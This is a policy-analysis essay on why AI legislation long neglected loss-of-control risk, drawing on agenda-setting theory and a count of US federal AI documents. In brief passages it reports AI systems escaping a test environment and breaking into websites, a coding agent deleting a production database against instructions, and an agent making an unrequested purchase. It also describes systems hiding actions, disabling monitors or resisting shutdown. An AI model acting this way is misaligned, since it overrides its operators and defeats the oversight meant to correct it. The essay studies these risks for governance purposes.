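# Why mainstream AI regulation debates have rarely addressed loss of control

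## What loss of control means and what counts as addressing it

Loss of control is the possibility that AI systems come to act outside the control of any person or institution, and that people then cannot regain control or can do so only at enormous cost. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced it. Researchers who study how advanced AI could fail treat it as one of the central risks. Yet until the middle of 2026, legislators, standards bodies and the governments that meet at AI summits mostly gave it little or no space. Observers disagree about why, and some think officials were right to leave the subject alone. Testing these explanations requires a definition of the risk narrow enough to tell whether a law addresses it, and a rule for what counts as addressing it.

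### The definition

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the definition with the broadest backing; nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the text. In a loss-of-control scenario, nobody any longer controls at least one general-purpose AI system, and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots and coding agents, can perform many kinds of task. The scenarios vary in severity, and some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

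The second half of that definition is new. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a case counts if recovery is possible but extremely hard. The 2026 wording includes such cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts the newer wording because it keeps planners focused on catastrophic cases.

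Other definitions are much broader. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term to any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, regardless of how costly it would be to regain control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that even a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. A policy practitioner interviewed for that paper called the term "poorly defined to date". The choice of definition affects any claim that regulation has neglected loss of control, because almost every law that demands reliable software has something to do with it on the widest reading, but few do on the 2026 reading.

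Researchers also separate active from passive loss. In active loss, the system works against the people who oversee it by hiding what it is doing, disabling a monitor or resisting shutdown. A small, contained case occurred in July 2026. According to The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026), two OpenAI systems escaped the company's closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into several websites, including Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel on AI, said the incident combined a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. People halted the incident, so it falls short of the 2026 definition. The panel did not predict severe loss of control from it, but did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

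People can lose control passively, without the AI system opposing them. They hand over important decisions, the decisions become too fast, complex or opaque to check, and anyone who slows down to check them loses ground to competitors. For example, a welfare agency might let an AI system screen claims for fraud and let most of its caseworkers go. Those who stayed would lose the skill of judging a claim from the file, and after some years the agency could not switch the system off without stopping payments. The last step is hypothetical, but the earlier ones have already happened. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes benefits applicants in the Netherlands whom an AI system wrongly flagged for fraud, people who lose skills after long reliance on AI, and organisations that cut staff on the false assumption that AI could replace them.

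Most of the research concerns active loss of control. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to the active kind and discuss parts of the passive kind under human autonomy. Searching laws for the phrase "loss of control" will therefore miss rules against over-reliance on machines, some of which are relevant to passive loss.

### Degrees of loss, and the missing account of control

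In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to sort the different meanings of "loss of control". They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. From 130 works they drew 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions from governance documents, but only 12 were concrete enough to put a price on. They placed these 12 by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). From this they derived three degrees of loss of control.

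- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to stop. A coding agent wiped a company's production database although its instructions forbade any change. OpenAI's agent Operator, asked only to find the cheapest option, went ahead and made the purchase.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and the system resists removal even as people pull machines offline. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
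- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as the main case. The other four scenarios belong here.

Deviation covers outcomes that cause less than about $1.4 billion in economic damage. This is the inflation-adjusted level at which the US Department of Homeland Security counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Stix and colleagues do not regard deviation as loss of control, because none of the scenarios with a damage estimate fell below that threshold. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion.

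The vocabulary is more solid than the measurement behind it. The scenarios say so little about persistence that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so their graph cannot show harms that are mild but permanent or devastating but brief. They also left out gradual human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain, which excludes much of passive loss of control.

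Chin and colleagues make a more basic criticism, that most writers on loss of control, including Stix and colleagues, never define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Someone in control must be able to set and revise goals, and also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates or tools whose goals fit their own. Any of these can fail, and an AI system can cause the failure without gaining control of anything. For example, courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence lose some of their ability to reach sound judgments.

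The complaint is not quite fair to the International AI Safety Report, whose glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. That is control over the machine, while Chin and colleagues are asking about people's control over their own affairs. Their account is better for thinking about passive loss, but it is too broad for judging legislation. Loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time and happens to individuals, companies and states, so rules on biased facial recognition or social media feeds would count as addressing it. Asking why regulators passed over one particular risk only makes sense with the narrower definition.

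### What loss of control is not

Misuse is the related risk that is easiest to distinguish from loss of control. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty a bank account fully controls the tool throughout and can be prosecuted. The two risks overlap when someone deliberately builds or instructs a system to escape human control.

Ordinary malfunction is closer to loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues place in the same broad category as reliability failures. A chatbot that invents a court ruling has malfunctioned, but it is not evading anyone, and its developer can correct it or take it offline. The severe loss-of-control scenarios require far more capable systems that use their capabilities to undermine oversight. Misalignment is also different from loss of control. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical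 Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a misaligned system may also stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough.

Human review causes the most confusion in legal texts, because a statute can cover human oversight at length without addressing loss of control. Many laws require that a person be able to check a single automated decision, such as a refused loan or a rejected job application. In the strongest version, which engineers call a human in the loop, someone approves each action before the system carries it out. This assumes that the system submits its decision and waits for approval. In active loss of control, the system acts without waiting or misleads the reviewer. In passive loss of control, the reviewer is still there but no longer has the time, knowledge or incentive to disagree. Human review can slow passive loss, but people tend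 to accept what automated systems recommend, and a duty to look at each case does not by itself give anyone the power to stop the whole system.

### Three communities and their idea of a risk

Three groups of people supply most of the expertise on which AI rules draw, and each means something different by "risk".

The compliance community consists of the regulators, lawyers, auditors and standards bodies who turn rules into duties that an inspector can check. Its typical tool is the audit, a formal review of whether an organisation conforms to a standard or policy. In practice, this community treats a risk as a harm that someone can describe in advance, assign to a responsible organisation and document. Regulators serve the public, while many of the lawyers and auditors work for the companies that have to comply.

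Ethics researchers study bias, surveillance, lack of accountability and other harms of AI systems in use. They see risk mainly as injustice that a system is already doing to people, and they speak for the people harmed, who often have the least power to object. Safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could fail or act against human intent, including catastrophically. They count a harm as a serious risk if it is severe enough, even when it is uncertain and has never happened. They aim to protect the public and future generations, although some safety researchers work for the companies that build the systems.

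Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured the divide between AI ethics and AI safety research using 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety publications and laboratories. Racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of recourse against automated decisions appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk, self-improving agents and tampering with an agent's reward signal almost only in the safety papers. By their classification, 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantively with the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side's framing outright, for instance by arguing that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

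That headline figure calls for some caution because it relies on a language model's classifications. The model's scores at first agreed only moderately with those of the two researchers, and agreement became substantial after the researchers had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgments. Silence on a topic also need not mean hostility, since a technical paper on outlier detection, for example, has no particular reason to discuss racial disparity. Still, an official who asks one field for advice will seldom hear the other field's concerns from it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did find common ground between the fields, notably on interpretability, weak benchmarks and inadequate governance.

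### Four levels of treatment

Whether a law or declaration "addresses" loss of control is a matter of degree. At the lowest level, the text mentions the risk. At the second it defines the risk, at the third it attaches a duty to it, and at the fourth an authority enforces that duty. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, for example, defines the risk. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the bill lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a loss-of-control scenario. The first is that an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators"; another is that it subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

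| Level | Test | The Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Does the risk appear in the text? | Yes |
| Definition | Can a reader tell what falls under it? | Yes, though the list is wide enough to take in mere deviations |
| Duty | Must somebody act on it? | Proposed: the Department of Energy would evaluate the likelihood of such scenarios |
| Enforcement | Does an authority check the duty and act on failures? | No: a bill binds nobody |

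The second row shows why the level alone is not enough. Operator's unwanted purchase went against its instructions and would satisfy the first item on the list, so officials enforcing a duty based on this definition could spend their time on deviations like this and never get to the severe cases. A rule can also have some effect on the risk without ever using the term. Each text therefore needs to be assessed for both the level it reaches and the kind of loss it covers.

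### Disagreement, places and dates

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how bad it could be. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Differences over evidence may not fully explain the dispute. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that views on how serious the risk is correlated closely with views on when, if ever, people should build AI that matches humans at nearly all mental work. Reading material on AI safety changed participants' views only modestly. The correlation doesn't show which view came first, but the findings suggest that more information alone would not bring the two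 sides together. Uuk and colleagues rate the experimental evidence "weakly plausible", which is a grade for its quality and not a probability. A legislator who left the risk out may therefore have overlooked it or sided with the experts who doubt it.

"Rarely addressed" describes most AI legislation up to 2025, but not Washington or London at the end of 2026. In November 2025 Stix and colleagues named several exceptions. California had included loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models must report, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill was before the US Senate, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI listed it as a systemic risk. More exceptions followed the July 2026 break-in. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, reported in August that members of Congress were demanding urgent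 action, and by the autumn loss of control was a subject of hearings, new bills and a prime minister's speech.

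## How issues reach or miss a policy agenda

The hearings and bills of autumn 2026 came decades after researchers began to write about loss of control. Such delays are common. Officials can give serious attention to only a few problems at once, and political scientists call that short list the policy agenda. They have studied for more than half a century why some problems reach it and others don't. Until mid-2026, loss of control had caused no disaster and had no identifiable victims, its probability was disputed, and experts had not agreed on a remedy. Most theories of agenda setting predate any law on AI, but each implies something different about a problem with these features.

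### Problems, remedies and openings

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent streams in policymaking. In the problem stream, people come to see that something is wrong, because a statistic worsens, a crisis occurs or an existing programme draws complaints. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and think tanks work on proposals, and the ones that survive look workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

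Major change becomes possible when the streams meet, which according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) requires close attention to the problem, a viable solution that already exists, and policymakers with both the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Most chances for major change pass unused. The solution usually has to come first, because attention tends to shift elsewhere before anyone can develop one.

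For loss of control, the policy stream seems the weakest of the three. A frightening experiment or a public letter can briefly draw attention to the problem even without a disaster. But a legislator who wanted to act in 2024 had to choose between licences, compulsory tests, a pause and more research, and experts disagreed about whether any of these would work. Kingdon's theory therefore predicts short bursts of attention, followed by texts that mention the risk but impose no duty to address it. It also predicts that any duties that do appear will be ones officials could borrow from other fields. California's requirement to report loss-of-control incidents fits this prediction, since aviation and medicine had incident reporting long before AI did.

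The prediction would fail if a government had public attention, favourable politics and a remedy that most specialists accepted, and still did nothing. A fair test has to date each stream separately, without reference to the outcome. Otherwise, researchers can too easily infer whether the policy window was open from whether the bill passed.

### Who handles the issue

*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for a book on American agenda-setting, begins with nuclear power. In 1955 Americans believed that it would make electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later they believed just as firmly that it was dangerous. If we take the dates literally, opinion had turned before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which suggests that people can come to see a technology as dangerous without a famous disaster.

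The theory starts from limited attention. Legislators cannot follow every subject, so they leave most of them to subsystems, small groups made up of a committee, an agency and the organisations that deal with both. The members share an understanding of the issue and change policy in small steps. People who lose arguments inside the group look for another venue, such as a different committee, a court or another level of government, where the issue is understood differently. If they succeed, newcomers spread the new understanding, people in other venues become interested, and policy can change a great deal in a short time. In *Subsystem collapse*, Hudson quotes a 1991 article by Baumgartner and Jones that uses the

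title phrase for the moment when interests unfriendly to an industry break into the process. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* bases the theory on political institutions and decision makers with limited rationality. The theory is meant to explain how one set of institutions can produce both many small accommodations and a significant number of radical departures.

By the early 2020s AI had subsystems of this sort in data protection, consumer protection and product safety. Their members mostly treated AI as a product that might be defective or a source of decisions that might be unfair. The theory predicts that such groups would refine their own rules for years and regard loss of control as outside their remit. Attention should then rise sharply once bodies with a different outlook, such as security committees, take up the issue. If attention instead grew slowly inside the same committees, in step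 with the research, that would count against this prediction. The theory doesn't explain why the rise should come in one year rather than three years earlier.

Venue theory assumes that someone is openly pressing the issue, but Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz were interested in issues that nobody presses. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) they define nondecision-making as a situation in which dominant values, accepted rules, power relations and instruments of force "effectively prevent certain grievances from developing into full-fledged issues". Their example comes from a sociological study of a small town, Springdale. School administrators there had serious complaints but kept quiet, although nobody had ruled against them, because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals.

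If an official leaves loss of control out of a draft because colleagues would laugh at it, records of adopted clauses will not show the omission. Bachrach and Baratz make a similar point about presidents who send Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. An observer who sees every proposal become law could easily mistake that for power over Congress.

Bachrach and Baratz's terms help separate the reasons officials might not address loss of control. An official who stays silent for fear of a penalty yields to power, and one who follows respected colleagues without any threat yields to influence. An official who finds the reasons for concentrating on other harms sound accepts authority. The resulting statute would omit loss of control in all three cases, but hidden pressure isn't needed to explain the third. Bachrach and Baratz also exclude from their concept of nondecision-making cases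 where officials consider an issue and decide not to act, which they regard as ordinary decisions.

Bachrach and Baratz concede that a nondecision cannot be observed, but argue that a researcher can observe both the latent issue and the "mobilization of bias", the values and procedures that suppress it. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the concept of a nondecision mixes covert control by particular people with a general bias that nobody need be directing. In AI policy, covert control should leave traces in lobbying records and deleted clauses, whereas a general bias should be visible in ordinary procedures, such as a risk template that has a field for how often a harm has occurred but no place to record one that never has.

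The theory also fits this case imperfectly, because the Springdale administrators had a grievance of their own, while the people who worried about loss of control were mostly researchers concerned for everybody. If the theory does apply, interviews should find officials who were concerned but kept it to themselves. It also predicts open and deliberate resistance once the issue surfaces, because quiet bias is no longer enough. Minutes showing that officials had discussed the risk freely and rejected it would be evidence against the theory.

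### Someone to hold responsible

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, an essay first published in 1989, Deborah Stone (2022) argues that a bad condition becomes a political problem when someone persuades others that human action caused it and could change it. She distinguishes four kinds of causal story. In an accidental story, no one is at fault. In an intentional story, a person or group knowingly does harm. *Developing Causal Stories*, a Maricopa Community Colleges textbook chapter, gives hurricanes and floods as examples of the first kind and cigarette manufacturers as an example of the second. In an inadvertent story, people act on purpose but do not foresee or want the result. In a mechanical story, machines, routines or other people following instructions carry out someone's will.

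Loss of control does not fit neatly into any of Stone's four causal stories. In its usual form it is inadvertent, since developers deliberately build a system that then pursues something they never intended, so they can plead good faith. The mechanical story fits software that does what its makers told it to, but not a system that does something else. If a speaker blames the AI itself, there is an intention but no person or company to sue. Passive loss of control is even harder to fit, because thousands of employers and agencies each hand over a few decisions and none of them causes the outcome alone. Stone considered such complex explanations politically weak because they offer no single point at which to intervene.

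The theory implies that legal duties will address misuse first, because misuse involves a criminal, then active loss of control, and finally passive loss. A body of law that covered passive loss in detail but ignored fraudsters and terrorists would refute this prediction. The theory also implies that attention will rise when an incident involves a named company and a named victim, as the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face did in July 2026. Before then, ethics researchers could point to a wrongly accused benefits claimant and the agency responsible, but safety researchers had no comparable victim or culprit.

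### Shocks and waning interest

Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, defines a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. In lecture slides based on his book *After Disaster*, he attributes the attention an event receives to media coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, attitudes towards policy, and how many voices mobilise to discuss it. He says the model works better for earthquakes than for hurricanes because there is more politics around earthquakes.

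His comparison of witnesses before Congress is more useful for AI than the general model. In hearings about a specific event, witnesses on both earthquakes and hurricanes talked mainly about disaster relief. In other hearings, hurricane witnesses still talked about relief, while earthquake witnesses turned to prevention through the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards. AI safety researchers resemble the earthquake specialists in having organised before a disaster. If AI follows this pattern, an incident would likely bring loss of control to officials' attention, but the first hearings would likely focus on the damage and who pays for it.

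Governments sometimes act before a disaster, so a simple version of the theory, in which policy requires one, is too strong. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons on the basis of a chemical prediction, seven years before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. A remedy was available, however, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants. The example favours Kingdon's explanation of why loss of control was slow to reach the agenda over Birkland's. Birkland's account would be weakened if the issue had risen steadily on the agenda without incidents, or if a serious and well-publicised incident had led to no hearings.

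Attention also has to last. In 1972, Anthony Downs described how it rises and falls, using environmental concern in the United States as his case. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) sets out the five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, Simonpoli (2023) explains that a highly undesirable condition exists but the public has hardly noticed it, or only the minority it hurts is aware of it. The second stage brings alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm about solving the problem. People then realise what significant progress would cost, their interest gradually declines, and the issue enters a post-problem stage in which interest occasionally revives. Downs expected this course for problems that hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and stop being exciting to watch.

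Loss of control matches this profile only in part. The race to build more capable AI benefits many users and investors, but the harm, if it came, would not be confined to a minority. The subject has always been dramatic, but until 2026 it gave reporters little new material, because they could only repeat that something might happen. Downs's cycle predicts surges of attention like that of 2023, each fading once governments see what sacrifices strong measures would require, even though the risk has not changed. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* reports that government organisational activity peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern, so new AI bodies should date from the surges. Attention that stayed high for years after the sacrifices became plain would be evidence against Downs, but the surge of autumn 2026 is still too recent to tell.

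### Pictures of the future

Officials' assumptions about what AI is for also affect which dangers they think to ask about. Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, treat a policy frame as a story about what needs fixing and how to fix it, and they draw on work that looks for what frames leave out. In European and American AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018, they found a frame in which problems such as neglect of society's needs stem partly from the dominance of a few large companies, and the remedy is a more active state and more public participation. A reader who accepts that diagnosis will ask who owns AI systems and who has a say in them, but may never ask whether the owners could stop a system if they wanted to.

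*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) makes a broader argument about sociotechnical imaginaries, the visions of the future that a society shares and its institutions sustain. It compares three manifestos by what future each describes, whose values count, what part science plays and how much people can still change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that misaligned superintelligence would disempower and wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen celebrates technology and free markets as the source of everything good. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants communities that technology has harmed to help shape it and to be free to refuse it.

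The three camps agree on almost nothing, but each manifesto presents the future as more or less settled unless readers adopt its remedy. MIRI's remedy is a global off-switch, Andreessen's is freedom from regulation, and DAIR's is pressure from below. Each view of the future therefore supports only a few policies, and options outside all three views get little consideration. Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same habit in government. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk classes in advance, as if the risks would not change. President Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which equates scale with danger. The order that replaced it in 2025 framed AI as a race for American leadership. Brazil's strategies treat AI as a condition of economic progress, and China's tie it to social stability and central planning.

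To a government that sees AI mainly as a source of national strength, concern about loss of control looks like an argument for falling behind. If this account is right, governments with access to the same research will treat the risk differently, and a change of government can alter policy texts even when the evidence hasn't changed. The account would be less plausible if countries with very different visions of AI converged on similar rules as experiments accumulated.

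The evidence so far is thin. Oldenburg and Papyshev use one manifesto to represent each camp, survey national policies briefly and selectively, and say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other route. A manifesto and a statute may also resemble each other because both were written in response to the same facts. The British example makes it harder to claim that policymakers simply neglected catastrophic risks, since Oldenburg and Papyshev find both these risks and present harms on the agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute.

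### The case for a low ranking

It is possible that nothing went wrong. Officials may have looked at loss of control, found the evidence weak and turned to harms that were certainly happening. A conscientious official could reason roughly as follows. The value of working on a problem depends on the probability of the harm (*p*), its size (*h*) and the share of it that a rule would prevent (*r*), set against the cost of the rule (*c*):

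*value per unit of cost = p × h × r / c*

An unjust refusal of benefits is a certain harm for the people already affected. It is modest but measurable, and a right of appeal can reduce it by a reasonable amount. The harm from loss of control could be enormous, but experts put its probability anywhere from negligible to alarming, and without an agreed remedy nobody could say much about how far a rule would reduce it. A rule that barely reduces the harm is worth little, even when the danger is great. Officials could reason this way without being ignorant, captured or afraid of ridicule. This reasoning also fits the judgement of Uuk and colleagues that the experimental evidence was only "weakly plausible".

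Oldenburg and Papyshev defend a version of this position. They want governments to collect cases in which AI has done harm, test policies on a small scale and revise them based on the results. They argue that procedures for complaint and redress are underdeveloped and that few people harmed in AI incidents receive compensation. Officials who spend time on hypothetical disasters have less time to address these problems.

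Safety researchers object that evidence of the worst outcomes may arrive only with the outcomes themselves. Oldenburg and Papyshev answer that governments can treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test, much as American nuclear regulators model improbable accidents while also learning from real ones such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They admit that the comparison may fail, because a society that has lost control of an AI system may get no second chance to improve its rules. They reply only that most AI failures today are observable and correctable. Officials can reasonably wait for evidence if small failures reliably come before large ones. But if a capable system could behave well until it was able to resist correction, waiting is risky, and the ranking above omits the value of acting early.

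This explanation can be tested like the others. If officials ranked the risk low, they should have left reasons in impact assessments or minutes, and been equally strict with other threats that had never materialised. Their attention should also have followed the research. The July 2026 break-in cannot settle the matter by itself, because it was both a shock and evidence of the risk, so careful and excitable officials alike would have reacted. Experiments that taught specialists something important but made no headlines are a better test. A rise in official attention after those experiments would suggest that the low ranking was a considered judgment, while a rise only when news coverage increased would be better explained by the theories of attention.

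### Predictions and tests

Several of these explanations may hold at once, in different places or years.

| Explanation | Prediction for loss of control | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| No usable remedy when attention came | Texts mention the risk without a duty, except for duties borrowed from other fields | The level of treatment in each law, with separate dates for proposals, attention and political openings |
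| Specialist groups with a settled view of AI | Years of small adjustments, then rapid change once new committees or agencies take over | Committee referrals, witness lists and agency remits over time |
| Pressure or bias that keeps the issue from a decision | Concerned officials stay silent; resistance becomes open when the issue surfaces | Interviews, early drafts, lobbying records, risk templates |
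| No clear culprit | Misuse attracts duties first, active loss later, passive loss last | Comparison of legal texts on all three |
| No sudden event | Little attention before a visible incident; afterwards, talk of damage before prevention | Hearings before and after incidents |
| A cycle of attention | Interest rises and fades while the risk does not; new bodies date from the peaks | Counts of news stories and debates, founding dates of institutes |
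| Shared pictures of the future | Governments with the same evidence treat the risk differently | National strategies and summit texts, especially across changes of government |
| A reasonable low ranking | Officials record their reasons, and attention follows research even without headlines | Impact assessments, appraisals of experiments, treatment of other unproven threats |

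## What laws and parliamentary debates mention

Counting how often laws and bills mention a risk is the simplest way to check whether legislators neglected it. The most detailed count covers the US federal government. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) scored 684 federal AI documents against a list of 24 risks. Of these, 646 (94.4%) did not mention AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, 28 mentioned it briefly, and ten covered it well.

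Misalignment, the usual starting point for active loss of control, was almost absent from federal documents up to January 2026, when the count ends. It is hard to say how much of this absence was neglect, because many of the documents cover subjects where nobody would expect misalignment to come up.

### How the count works

The documents come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities launched in 2024. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues set out its inclusion rules in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. A text must address AI "directly and substantively". Screeners reject texts that mention AI only in passing, or only in the findings that Congress sometimes puts in a bill. They also exclude general laws that happen to apply to AI, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, though they would include a recent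 regulation applying that Act to discriminatory AI. The archive would therefore omit an old law that let an agency shut down any dangerous machinery, even if that law were the government's best tool against a system that nobody could control.

AGORA's staff also divide long laws into parts and treat each part as a document. This greatly affects document counts because of the National Defense Authorization Act, the very long annual law that authorises US military spending. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) covers the archive's 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 came from the defence acts, including one that orders the Pentagon to design a pilot programme that uses AI to plan aerial refuelling. In the count by Hung and colleagues, a provision like this counts as much as a presidential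 order on the whole of AI policy.

The list of risks comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues AI risks and the rules that address them. For each risk, a document scores 1 if it does not mention the risk and 2 if it mentions it briefly, in at most a few sentences, with no specific measures. It scores 3, which Hung and colleagues call good coverage, if it clearly describes measures or procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. The document has to address the risk itself, so a bill that sets up an oversight board does not count as covering governance failure unless it also describes how such a board might fail.

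None of these scores shows that anyone has a legal duty. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, would probably earn a 3. Hung and colleagues included every federal document in AGORA whose last major activity, such as its proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026, so dead bills count the same as laws in force.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the documents. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, had developed the method in a pilot with CSET, the Georgetown centre behind AGORA. They compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose the model that did best. Six documents are very few for testing a rare category. If about one document in 18 mentions misalignment, six documents picked at random would contain no mention of it roughly seven times in ten, so the pilot may never have tested the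 model on this risk.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the model tends to flag coverage when a document merely uses the language of governance. If the model wrongly flagged just 2% of the documents that never mention misalignment, about 13 of the 38 mentions would be mistakes. Missed mentions would have to be very common to change the main result. Even if the model had missed two mentions for every one it found, five in six documents would still omit the risk. The 94.4% figure is therefore sound as a rough estimate, but the difference between 38 documents and 36 is too small to be meaningful.

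### What federal documents say about AI risks

The MIT list has no separate category for loss of control. The closest match for active loss is the category on AI pursuing its own goals, although it also includes systems that merely act against ethical standards. The closest match for passive loss is loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people handing key decisions to AI systems. The dangerous capabilities category is also relevant because its definition includes deception and self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself).

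The table gives the counts by Hung and colleagues for these categories and for some of the risks that compete with them for attention.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it well | Share of mentions with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
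| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 | 39% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 43% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Inequality and decline in job quality | 36 | 7 | 19% |

On a generous reading, all three categories relate to loss of control. Together they contain between 123 and 225 documents, since some documents surely appear in more than one category. That is at most a third of the corpus.

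Given examples like the refuelling programme, a fairer test is whether documents on dangerous AI mention misalignment. Most do not. Even if all 38 documents on misalignment were among the 123 that mention dangerous capabilities, the other 85 would not consider that a system might use those capabilities for its own ends. Their drafters may have worried mainly about criminals and hostile states. This is better evidence of a gap than the 94.4% figure, because misalignment is relevant to the subject of these documents.

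Deborah Stone's account of blame implied that duties would address misuse first, then active loss of control and finally passive loss. As predicted, far more federal documents mention misuse than either kind of loss of control, with 160 mentioning fraud and 112 mentioning weapons and cyberattacks. But more mention passive loss than active loss. This may be because officials already know how to write rules requiring a human decision-maker, and such rules fall naturally under human agency. The comparison is rough because a document can cover a risk well without imposing any duty.

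The AGORA count stops six months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Updating it would show whether the bills of autumn 2026 changed the pattern, but would miss much of the reaction in Congress, because AGORA collects laws, standards and similar texts, not remarks at hearings.

### Whether present harms crowded out loss of control

Federal documents offer little support for the claim, sometimes made by people who worry about loss of control, that legislators overlook it because they focus on bias, jobs and the environment. The documents mention environmental harm exactly as often as misalignment and inequality slightly less often, and they are no more likely to cover either topic well when they mention it. They mention discrimination more than twice as often as misalignment, and nearly four times as many documents cover it well, but 87% of the documents do not mention discrimination either.

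Hung and colleagues do not report which risks appear together, but their totals limit how much crowding out could have happened within documents. If no document mentioned more than one of discrimination, environmental harm and inequality, and none of these documents mentioned misalignment, they would account for 161 of the 646 omissions of misalignment. At least 485 documents therefore mentioned neither misalignment nor any of these three harms. Ethics researchers also study other harms, such as surveillance, so the limit on crowding out is somewhat higher. A committee can also spend a year on one problem and never get to another, which a count of texts would not show.

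The claim is more plausible if "present harms" includes hacking, privacy breaches and fraud, which federal documents mention often. But then it no longer describes a contest between safety researchers and ethics researchers, because both groups' main concerns got less space than computer security did.

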